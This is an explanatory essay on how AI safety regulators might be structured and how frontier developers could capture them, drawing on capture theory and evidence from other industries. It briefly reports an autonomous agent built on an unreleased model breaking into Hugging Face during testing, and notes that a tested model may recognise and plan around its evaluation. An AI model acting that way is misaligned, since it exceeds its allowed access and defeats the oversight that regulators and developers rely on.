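# Choosing an institutional model for AI safety regulators, and the risk of regulatory capture

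## What an AI safety regulator does and what capture means

An AI safety regulator is a body with authority over the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, charged with keeping their systems from seriously harming the public. The debate about such bodies centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government that wants a regulator can choose among several older forms, from the drug regulator to the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. These forms differ in what the regulator can force a company to do, how much of the company's work its staff can follow, and how easily companies can steer it. Economists and political scientists call this last danger regulatory capture.

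### The regulator's four tasks

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model next month. Its engineers have found that the model can locate flaws in other people's software and write working attacks that exploit them. A regulator must do four things before anyone can say with authority whether the release should go ahead.

The regulator has to set a standard for how much help to an attacker is too much and which safeguards would make up for it. One standard might allow the release if the model refused hacking requests from the public and served only vetted security firms, while a stricter one might not. The regulator also has to know that the model exists, what the company's internal tests found and how the model behaves with its safeguards off. Then it must judge whether the evidence meets the standard. The answer is rarely obvious, because a model that finds flaws for attackers also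 finds them for the people who repair them. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. If the model fails, the regulator has to compel a change by delaying the release, ordering a repair, imposing a fine or having the model withdrawn.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early white paper, gives a similar list of three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, ways of giving regulators visibility into development, and mechanisms for making companies comply. It is useful to separate compliance into judging whether a model is safe and compelling its developer to act, because different bodies can do each. A private laboratory can conclude that a model is dangerous, but stopping its release takes legal authority. Employees of OpenAI, Google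 DeepMind and Microsoft were among the paper's 24 authors, so people from the industry helped develop the terms used to discuss its regulation from early on.

A regulator that lacks one of the four is in trouble, however well it does the others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to the models it had just released. The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The government plainly had the power to compel, but without a law written for the purpose, neither the company nor the public had a settled standard for checking the decision.

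### Five institutional models

Five features define a regulator's institutional model: who staffs the regulator, who pays for it, what it may compel, when it acts and whom it answers to. The table describes typical versions of five models. Real regulators often mix them.

| Model | Staff | Funding | Powers | Timing | Answers to | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-style body | Investigators and lawyers | Taxpayers | Demands evidence and seeks penalties | After a suspected breach | Courts and the legislature | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in its consumer-protection work |
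| Security-agency model | Intelligence, defence and national-security officials | Taxpayers | Restricts access or activity on security grounds, largely in secret | Before or after release | The executive, and legislators in closed session | US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors that handle classified work |
| Expert agency | Civilian scientists, engineers and other specialists | Taxpayers, sometimes with industry fees | Sets safety rules and may approve or refuse products | Often before release | The executive, the legislature and courts | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
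| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | Its own professional staff | Member companies | Makes rules for members and disciplines them | Continuously | Its board and the government agency above it | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers |
| Licensed evaluator, or independent verification organisation (IVO) | Private technical examiners | Often the companies it evaluates | Judges whether safety measures are adequate | Before release or at intervals | The government that licenses or designates it | Credit-rating agencies |

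Regulators differ in what they can do and when they can act. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, and the AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* attributes the agency's effectiveness to that power. An enforcer such as the FTC mostly acts after a product's release, and the institute considers its penalties little more than a routine expense for the largest technology firms. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) such as FINRA gets much of its power from the state, because it works under federal securities law and the supervision of a government agency. Much of the knowledge needed to design licensed evaluators does not yet exist, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), although companies are already signing agreements with evaluators of their choice.

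A check before release may also come too late, because a model can cause harm while it is still being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing, so it apparently would not have covered the break-in that prompted it.

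Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have pointed to aviation, brokerage and nuclear bodies, respectively, as models for AI oversight. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

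### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulation as captured when, in law or in application, it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". People often use the word more loosely, for any decision that pleases an industry. A single bad decision does not meet the book's definition, and neither does a rule that merely happens to profit the companies.

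The regulator might allow the release of the model that can write cyberattacks after meeting with the developer's engineers. If the engineers correctly explained that the attacks work only on obsolete software, the meeting was ordinary consultation and the public benefited. Wei, Ezell and colleagues stress in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that some industry participation is desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. If the regulator's staff simply misread the test results, the failure is incompetence, and if an official took a bribe, it is corruption. Capture can involve bribery but does not require it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists gaps in expertise, the movement of staff between regulator and industry, and the power to set the agenda as its more usual channels.

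Suppose instead that the developer had spent two years persuading the regulator to count only attacks that a model completes without human help, knowing that this definition would let dangerous models pass. If the regulator then applied the definition to one release after another, this would be capture, even if nobody had broken a law and the officials sincerely believed in the definition.

The term "public interest" is hard to define. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 distinct goals, of which preventing harm was the only one nearly everyone shared. Carpenter, writing on the website ProMarket, proposes a workable test, which is to treat the statute's purpose as the public interest and ask whether the industry has pulled the agency away from it. This test suits an agency with a clear law behind it but is much less useful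 where the industry shaped the law.

It therefore matters which body the industry has captured. George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory of capture, drew his classic examples, limits on truck weights and occupational licensing, largely from laws that state legislatures had passed. Even an honest and expert agency serves the industry when it enforces such a law, and no choice of institutional model can fix that. If the industry captures the agency instead, the law may be sound but the agency comes to apply it in the industry's favour. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would favour the railroads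 more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss rightly object that it records one interested man's prediction and does not show how the commission behaved.

At least one frontier AI company has already tried to influence the legislation that would govern it. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also set the bar for blocking a dangerous model so high that critics doubted any government would use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. This is attempted influence rather than capture, since Congress has not enacted the bill. It still shows that a company can try to determine a regulator's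 powers before the regulator exists.

### Strong and weak capture

Capture is weak if the industry has made a rule worse than it should be but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off without it. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter express this distinction using B for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs and C for the loss that capture causes. Capture is weak while B − K − C stays above a chosen cutoff, and strong once it falls below.

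Suppose a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4. If capture destroys 3 of the benefits, a net gain of 3 remains, so it makes sense to keep the rule and reduce the industry's influence. If capture destroys 7, the public loses 1 and should scrap the rule or start again with a new one. Capture is weak as long as the public's net benefit stays above zero, so an industry could get its way on almost everything and the capture would still be weak if the remaining benefits were large enough.

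Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, but their evidence comes mostly from American agencies in older industries and may not apply to AI. A meaningless safety approval could do harm if it led customers and legislators to relax. Olney recommended this kind of nominal supervision.

A captured rule can be too strict or too weak. Older work on capture focused on rules that were too strict, because established firms can use costly requirements to keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They use corrosive capture for cases where companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In the cyberattack example, corrosive capture might lead to a danger threshold so high that no model ever reaches it. Entry-barrier capture might lead to a year of compulsory tests for every model, even harmless ones, which the largest developers could afford but a start-up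 could not. Axios reports that critics fear certification schemes would have this effect, since the biggest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through them. Moss and Carpenter think pressure to weaken rules is now probably the more common kind across industries, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried about the same pressure in AI. The two kinds of capture call for opposite corrections, so an accusation of capture is of little use unless the accuser specifies which kind.

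### Why AI makes the choice hard

Very few companies train frontier models. Six chief executives signed the September 2026 accord on AI between President Trump and the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and one of them runs Nvidia, which is chiefly a chipmaker. Unlike a food inspector, who can compare thousands of kitchens, an AI regulator has only a handful of companies to compare. If one of them stops cooperating, the regulator can no longer see what a large part of the industry is doing.

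People who can test these models well are also scarce, and CFR notes that their expertise is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. A regulator can hire from the companies it oversees, but those staff will have former colleagues, and perhaps future employers, at the companies. If it hires elsewhere, it risks missing what the evidence shows. Developers typically grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, so evaluators who want access to the next release have a reason to be agreeable.

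The pace of AI development also makes oversight harder, because a certificate describes a model on the day of the test and the developer may change the model the week after. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that older systems of oversight worked within one country's borders, on slower technologies whose harms people could describe in advance and mostly undo. Frontier AI fits each of those conditions less well, and unlike an aircraft, the system being tested may be able to understand the test and plan around it.

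The regulator cannot simply publish its reasons, because a report on exactly how a model breaks into software would show attackers how to do it. CFR adds that a body with early access to every company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, which is a fair argument for involving security agencies. But if outsiders cannot see the evidence, they cannot easily tell a sound approval from a captured one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, companies have superior information and resources are concentrated, and frontier AI meets all three conditions.

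### The position in December 2026

The European Union has a regulator with binding powers, the European Commission's AI Office, and several US states, including California and New York, have passed laws on frontier developers. The form of a US federal regulator is undecided. The September accord is voluntary, although the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave testing to independent verification organisations. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland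 Security. Democrats take control of both chambers in January with Trump still in the White House, and AI policy could go to a new select panel or stay with existing committees, some of whose incoming leaders are lobbying to keep their jurisdiction (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AP found no clear consensus among lawmakers on the core of a federal law, or on whether it should override state laws.

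## How regulated firms come to steer their regulators

### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

The economic theory of capture starts from what companies want from government. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, observed that only the state has the power to coerce. An industry can profit from that power through subsidies, barriers against newcomers, restrictions on rival products or fixed prices. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer barriers to cash, because new entrants would take a share of any subsidy. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not let in a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he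 never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although nearly everyone now associates it with him.

Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses little. By Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year and were worth $2.5 billion to the industry. The cost was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, too little to justify hiring a lobbyist, while the oil companies gained enough to justify lobbying permanently.

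Elections do little to curb firms' influence over their regulators, because a voter chooses one representative for every issue at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies and wins few votes. In return for favours, industries offer the two things a political party needs, which are votes and resources such as campaign money or jobs for party workers.

Stigler's conclusion goes further than his evidence. His best test concerned the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over long distances, at which trucks competed with them less. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Organised interests evidently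 mattered, but the railroads were trying to influence the regulation of their competitors rather than their own, and the farmers wanted looser limits. Stigler ran a similar test on the licensing of 11 occupations and admitted that its results were "not robust". An essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

In 1976, the economist Sam Peltzman extended the theory to allow for officials who weigh competing interests, so that business does not always win. He also thinks a rule can protect the public and still favour large firms, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. For example, big drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many small banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 imposed expensive safety rules.

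Frontier AI fits Stigler's account fairly well. He conjectured that concentrated industries can put more resources into winning legislation, and few industries are as concentrated as this one. A weak safety rule slightly raises everyone's chance of harm, which is even harder to notice than $25 in higher fuel prices. But after a visible accident, such as the one that preceded the AI Kill Switch Act, voters learn what is at stake without having to look for it.

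### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a rule because it would profit does better if someone else argues for the rule on moral grounds. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", using the example of American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other.

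The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI over public regulation, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI safety. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and casts them as the Baptists. It casts established developers as the bootleggers, because they could use safety rules to raise their rivals' costs. In a hypothetical case, a licence requires $20 million of testing. This would add 2% to the costs of a developer spending $1 billion on a model, but would use up half the money of a start-up with $40 million.

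R Street argues that established AI companies have a strong motive to use regulation against competitors. Five or six developers have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices for a given quality of model have fallen by about 80% since 2023. But R Street does not identify a safety rule that an AI company obtained for this purpose. Only three of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mentioned the use of regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That argument has looked weaker since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R Street cites the model as a sign that newcomers can still challenge the leaders.

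The theory is a useful warning, but it is not a test of whether a rule is good. The Baptists may be right about the danger, and a rule that prevents a disaster can be worth having even if it enriches OpenAI. Critics should ask what harm the rule prevents and whether a cheaper version would prevent it equally well. They should also check who is alleging capture. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies' warnings about it, since a company that wants no regulation at all can discredit a proposal by saying it favors larger rivals.

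### The price of an honest report

Stigler explained why an industry wants to influence regulation but said little about what happens inside the agency. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991) filled this gap with a mathematical model of a legislature, an agency and a monopoly firm.

The firm knows how cheaply it can produce, but the legislature, which pays its costs, does not. The agency has the time and skill to investigate, and it sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide proof but cannot forge it. If the agency reports that the firm is efficient, the legislature pays the firm no more than it needs. If the agency hides the proof, the efficient firm can pass itself off as inefficient and collect more than it needs. That excess, Δ, is the most the firm would spend to keep the agency quiet.

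The firm cannot hand over the whole amount, because favours lose value on the way. Laffont and Tirole assume that a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ). The extra cost λ is high when bribery could lead to prison, when officials would rather have money than an expensive dinner, or when they would feel ashamed of betraying the public. A firm that spends Δ can therefore give the agency a benefit of only Δ/(1 + λ). The agency has no reason to hide what it knows as long as

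reward for reporting ≥ Δ / (1 + λ).

In an invented example, an agency learns that a developer's new model fails a safety test, and reporting the result would delay the release and cost the developer $100 million. Favours are hard to give, so λ is 4, meaning the developer must spend $5 to provide $1 of benefit. It could then offer the responsible officials benefits worth up to $20 million to keep quiet. To outbid it, the government would have to promise them at least $20 million for an honest report, which is more than any civil service pays.

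Officials do report bad news without such bonuses, and the model can account for this by representing a strong sense of duty as a very large λ. Laffont and Tirole also consider many favours other than cash. They say that bribes are uncommon and that hopes of a later job in the industry are more pervasive. Friendship can make an official more lenient, and a company can also reward a cooperative agency by not criticising it in public.

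The calculation is most useful for showing where a government could intervene. Since the government cannot raise the reward very far, it has to reduce what the company gains from silence, make favours harder for the company to provide, or add a second monitor who might reveal the evidence anyway.

### Making silence less valuable

The first remedy reduces Δ by limiting the agency's discretion, which Laffont and Tirole measure by how much the final decision depends on the agency's report. If every model above a certain size had to wait 60 days before release, whatever the tests showed, a developer could not release a model sooner by getting the agency to hide a bad result. But the rule would also delay harmless models and make no use of what the agency's experts had learned, so limiting discretion gives up some of the benefit of having an expert agency.

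The loss occurs even if no company offers a favour. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature protects itself in advance by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs. This makes the hidden information less valuable but raises prices. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules meant to prevent it to the larger part below the water. The industry can lose too, because an efficient firm in their model earns less when collusion is possible.

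In the simplest version of Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm's stake disappears if the legislature is willing to close an inefficient firm, because the firm then gains nothing by pretending to be inefficient. A rule that keeps an AI model off the market until its developer proves it safe works in a loosely similar way, because the agency can no longer let a release go ahead by saying nothing. But the developer then needs a favourable verdict and has a reason to buy a false one. Laffont and Tirole rule this out by assuming that nobody can forge evidence. That assumption fits AI poorly, because there is no settled science of testing and a lenient reading of ambiguous results can pass as honest judgement.

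A government can also raise λ by banning gifts, publishing records of meetings and making officials wait before they join the industry. But Laffont and Tirole warn that limits on later employment are harmful where industry expertise is scarce, as it is in AI, because good candidates may refuse the government job. They also quote the view that conflict-of-interest laws are almost impossible to enforce unless the violation is flagrant. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that economists often treat bribes and promises of future jobs as substitutes. If so, a ban on gifts helps only until the company switches to another kind of favour.

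The remaining remedy is to involve more parties in oversight. *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior*, by Laffont and Martimort, shows that splitting tasks among several regulators can reduce each one's ability to make harmful deals, even if none of them is especially public-spirited. Advocacy groups can play a similar role. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (1988), Laffont and Tirole model these groups as watchdogs that can challenge a proposed rule at a public hearing, since the agency may have sided with the industry.

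The table extends the invented example, on the assumption that the developer cannot influence the second monitor, who may discover the failed test independently. If the chance of discovery is 90%, the first agency's silence is worth a tenth as much.

| Remedy | Value of silence before any second check (Δ) | Cost to the developer of $1 in favours (1 + λ) | Chance that a second monitor finds the evidence | Reward needed |
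|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $5 | 0% | $20 million |
| Limit discretion | $10 million | $5 | 0% | $2 million |
| Make favours costlier | $100 million | $10 | 0% | $10 million |
| Add a second monitor | $100 million | $5 | 90% | $2 million |
| All three | $10 million | $10 | 90% | $100,000 |

No single remedy reduces the reward to an amount a public salary could cover, but together they cut it by a factor of 200. The figures are made up, and a real second monitor would rarely be as reliable or independent as this one. Multiplying the safeguards' effects is still sound, which is a reason to prefer several moderate safeguards to one very strict one.

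### Going over the agency's head

Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature serves the public, which they call an oversimplification. If a company can influence legislators, it may not need to offer the agency anything. The US Congress can reorganise or abolish an agency, take away part of its jurisdiction, cut its budget or subject its leaders to an embarrassing investigation. Companies can encourage legislators to do this with campaign contributions and the votes of employees, suppliers and towns that depend on them. Even an honest official with excellent evidence may avoid a fight with a popular company to protect the agency.

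Funding gives companies a less visible form of control over their regulators. In the model, the agency's chance of finding evidence depends on its investigation budget, so a legislature that underfunds the agency helps the company even if every inspector is incorruptible. Fees from the industry can protect an agency from a hostile legislature, but they make it depend on the companies it regulates, much as auditors depend on the companies that pay them. An academic told Wei and colleagues that companies can also help fund some government roles that have no public funding or require money from a third party.

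Higher pay for the agency's staff would not solve either problem. Stigler made a related point about the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator, which economists routinely accused of favouring the railroads. He thought this criticism was as pointless as scolding a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward its members for something other than serving the industry.

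### Depending on the company's information

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency finds the evidence itself, but in practice a regulator gets much of its evidence from the company, which chooses what to measure, what to hand over and how to describe it. Accepting the company's figures saves the regulator months of work and gives it something to report, while the company keeps its advantage. Both benefit without exchanging a favour or even discussing the arrangement, so a ban on gifts doesn't prevent it.

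Several people told Wei and colleagues that AI companies manage information in this way. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Interviewees also described slow replies to official questions and carefully selected examples of AI doing good. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. An outsider with a sensible argument can still lose such a debate, because the other side has all the numbers and can produce more.

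A company can also influence the result of a safety test by choosing the test, for instance one that counts only cyberattacks an AI model completes without human help. Every report can then be accurate, so checking the arithmetic will not reveal the problem. The regulator needs staff who understand why the test is unsuitable, and it needs the authority to demand a different one.

Dependence on company data becomes capture only when the company misleads the regulator on purpose. Outsiders often struggle to tell deliberate deception from an honest mistake, because both produce the same lenient decision and the proof of intent is in the company's files.

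### Cultural capture

Regulators can also come to see the world as the industry does. The best-known description of this process is *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), by the legal scholar James Kwak. It argues that before the 2008 crisis, American financial regulators had reasons beyond self-interest to cooperate with the banks, because the industry had convinced them that deregulation was good for the public.

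ProMarket quotes the three mechanisms he proposed. People adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, so a supervisor who thinks of herself as a finance professional may trust bankers more than consumer advocates. People also defer to those of higher social or intellectual status. Finally, their relationships influence them, and an examiner who has worked inside the same bank for years may not want to call a friend's figures misleading. None of this requires dishonesty, and the officials may sincerely deny that anyone has influenced them.

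Status seems to matter most in AI so far. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that some politicians wanted to be close to famous technology executives, and that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as out of date. The industry's message was that people who build AI systems understand them and so do not fear them. No interviewee thought regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. This is only weak evidence that AI regulators are immune to such identification, since the United States was not yet enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI and had few regulators who could have identified with the industry.

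Cultural capture is difficult to prove. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that every regulatory decision has many possible causes, and that data on things like whose children go to school together are hard to find. The concept is also unsettled. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 works, found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms, so critics can too easily use it to explain any decision they dislike.

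If the theory is even partly right, however, Laffont and Tirole's remedies are incomplete. A bonus for reporting danger does little when the official sees no danger in the evidence. An agency can also recruit people from several professions, consult experts who do not work for the industry, and assign somebody to argue against each approval. These measures will probably slow decisions and annoy the staff, but catching a shared mistake is worth the delay and annoyance.

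### Tripartism and its critics

Some of the obvious protections against capture also make regulation worse, as Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain in their 1991 article *Tripartism*. An inspector who deals with the same company for years can learn when to trust it and get a hazard fixed without a lawsuit. The same relationship also makes capture and corruption easier. Governments can guard against this by rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion or having one agency regulate several industries, but each step makes cooperation harder.

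In *Responsive regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose keeping the relationship between regulator and company but adding a public-interest group as a second monitor. The group would receive the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. In AI, an organisation of security researchers might read the developer's test results, question its engineers and sue if the agency approved a release that broke the law. The group would not need a bonus to speak up because it already wants evidence of danger to come out.

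The two men also concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. For example, the public would be better off if an agency overlooked a paperwork violation because the company had voluntarily repaired a serious hazard. Carpenter and Moss's definition would not count this as capture at all, so the disagreement is partly about words. Either way, a regulator's leniency is poor evidence that it is failing the public until somebody has checked what the public received in return.

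Companies can capture public-interest groups too. A developer could donate to a group, hire its director or flatter it with privileged access. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite did not take the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough, so their proposals are unlikely to help the general public. Ayres and Braithwaite's own answer to the risk of capture is "contestable guardianship", in which rival groups can compete for the guardian's seat. If the guardian becomes too friendly with the company, a rival can expose the failure and take its place.

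This answer works well where rivals can see what the guardian is doing. In frontier AI, the guardian would have to keep dangerous evidence secret, so a competing group could not tell whether the guardian had accepted a weak safeguard or a strong one. Skilled testers are also so scarce that there might be no credible competitor. Giving two groups full access would be safer than giving it to one, although each additional person who sees the evidence increases the risk of a leak.

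Laffont and Tirole also warn that environmentalists and a polluting company can both want the regulator to withhold information. In one version of their model, a factory's pollution rises with its output, and the legislature orders less output when it does not know the factory's true costs. Environmentalists then get less pollution, and the company can still claim a larger payment. The two groups become "objective accomplices" in keeping the agency quiet, and their pressures add up instead of cancelling out. If the company can reduce pollution without cutting output, the environmentalists gain from accurate information and no longer have a reason to suppress it. Similarly, a group that opposes every release of an AI model would have a reason to hide evidence that a safeguard works. The seat should go to groups that want accurate findings even when they dislike them.

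### Six channels to check

A regulator's institutional model determines which kinds of influence it is most exposed to. The table lists careers separately from other favours because a promised job may never be recorded and rules against such promises can drive away the experts the regulator needs. Staff also move between regulators and industry, a pattern known as the revolving door, and how strongly this affects decisions is an empirical question.

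| Channel | What to ask about each model |
|---|---|
| Favours | Can companies give decision-makers money, gifts, hospitality or useful publicity, and would anyone outside find out? |
| Careers | Do staff come from the companies they oversee or hope to work there next, and could the regulator hire enough experts if it banned this? |
| Information | Can the regulator get raw records and run its own tests, or does it judge what the company chooses to show? |
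| Culture | Do staff share a profession, social circle or workplace with the company's employees, and is anyone responsible for disagreeing with them? |
| Funding | Who pays the regulator, and can a company reduce the payment or take its business elsewhere after an unfavourable decision? |
| Political pressure | Can a company persuade elected officials to overrule the regulator, dismiss its leaders or narrow its powers? |

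## How capture is tested for, and the evidence from AI policy

### Why a favourable decision is not proof

After the largest American textile companies met a federal limit on cotton dust, they stopped asking the government to change it. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that the companies now valued the rule because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss treat his conclusion as an example of diagnosing capture too quickly. Rules also survive because of inertia, because American law is hard to change, or because the public supports them, and the companies' silence is consistent with all of these explanations.

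Stigler encouraged people to infer capture from who benefits when he wrote that the true purpose of a policy should be deduced from its effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out the flaw, which is that every regulation makes somebody richer and somebody else poorer. There is therefore always a winner to suspect of capture. Someone using this method would conclude that testing firms had captured the legislature if it passed a law making AI developers hire outside testers, and that the developers had captured it if the law were repealed.

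People can make the same mistake when an official takes a job in industry. Carpenter and Moss mention a member of the US telecommunications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and later became a vice-president at a company the agency regulated. They consider capture plausible in cases like this, but a company may also want to hire an official who voted for its position on the merits.

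Other scholars accept less evidence. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor, debated the definition of capture with Carpenter on a panel covered in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016). *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes Shapiro's definition, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt policies that the regulated companies favour. Outsiders can check for this pattern without seeing private files, so the definition is useful for flagging possible capture. But it would also count an agency as captured if the agency consistently sided with the industry because the industry was right.

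### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

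A developer might persuade a regulator to count only cyberattacks that a model completes without human help. To show that this is capture, an accuser might start from the claim that regulation should keep unskilled people from using AI to break into hospital computers. That claim is specific enough for critics to dispute, unlike the claim that regulation should "serve the people", which nobody could refute. The accuser then needs a baseline to measure the change against, such as the wording of the statute, an earlier rule or a recommendation from the agency's own staff. Finally, she has to connect the change to the developer, perhaps with a memo showing that its managers knew the narrower definition would let dangerous models pass, and with drafts showing that the regulator adopted it at the developer's request.

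The third part is the hardest, and Carpenter and Moss say that claims of capture very often leave it out. Showing a motive is not enough, because almost every company has a motive to weaken the rules it must follow. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that admitted no new long-distance carriers for decades, comes closest to passing. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss say that proof that the airlines' efforts produced the board's policies is still hard to find.

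If the best-known example of capture doesn't clearly pass a test, that test will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss concede this, but believe false accusations are currently the more common error. Their requirement that the industry "knowingly" push policy away from the public interest is especially strict. Executives who lobby against a safety rule often believe the rule is bad for everyone, so their company could do great damage without meeting the definition.

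Lobbying records, meeting diaries and job moves are good evidence of influence, but proving capture also requires showing that the influence changed a decision and left the public worse off. That strict standard makes sense for accusing a particular agency. A legislature designing a new agency needs much less evidence, because it only has to know which kinds of influence are likely and how much harm they could do.

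### Why a regulator might be lenient or tough before changing jobs

The revolving door is the easiest channel of influence for researchers to count, because career moves are recorded. Economists predict that an official who hopes for a job in the industry may either go easy on companies to please a future employer or be unusually tough to show how good she is. How she behaves should depend on the employer, which will reward leniency if it wants her friends inside the agency and skill if it wants her knowledge of the rules.

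deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested these predictions on the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 of its lawyers, who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 58% of the lawyers were still at the SEC when the data ended, 11% had left for other employers and 31% had joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. They did not use victories, because 93% of the cases settled and a settlement can come from strength or weakness.

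In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms had obtained larger sums than their colleagues. They were no different in how often they had set off criminal proceedings or charged the chief executive. However, the lawyers who went on to firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Recruits to a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation in such work had obtained 28% more in damages than recruits to a firm at the median. They were also 6.8% more likely to have set off criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to have charged the chief executive.

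Perhaps the best lawyers both win more and get the best offers. The researchers tried to account for this by controlling for education and experience. They also noted that talented lawyers leave for many kinds of firm, yet the extra toughness appeared only among those who joined firms specializing in SEC work.

There were also signs of leniency. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms were weaker enforcers on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if they joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts are likely to be worth most in those two cases, so the exceptions fit the theory fairly well.

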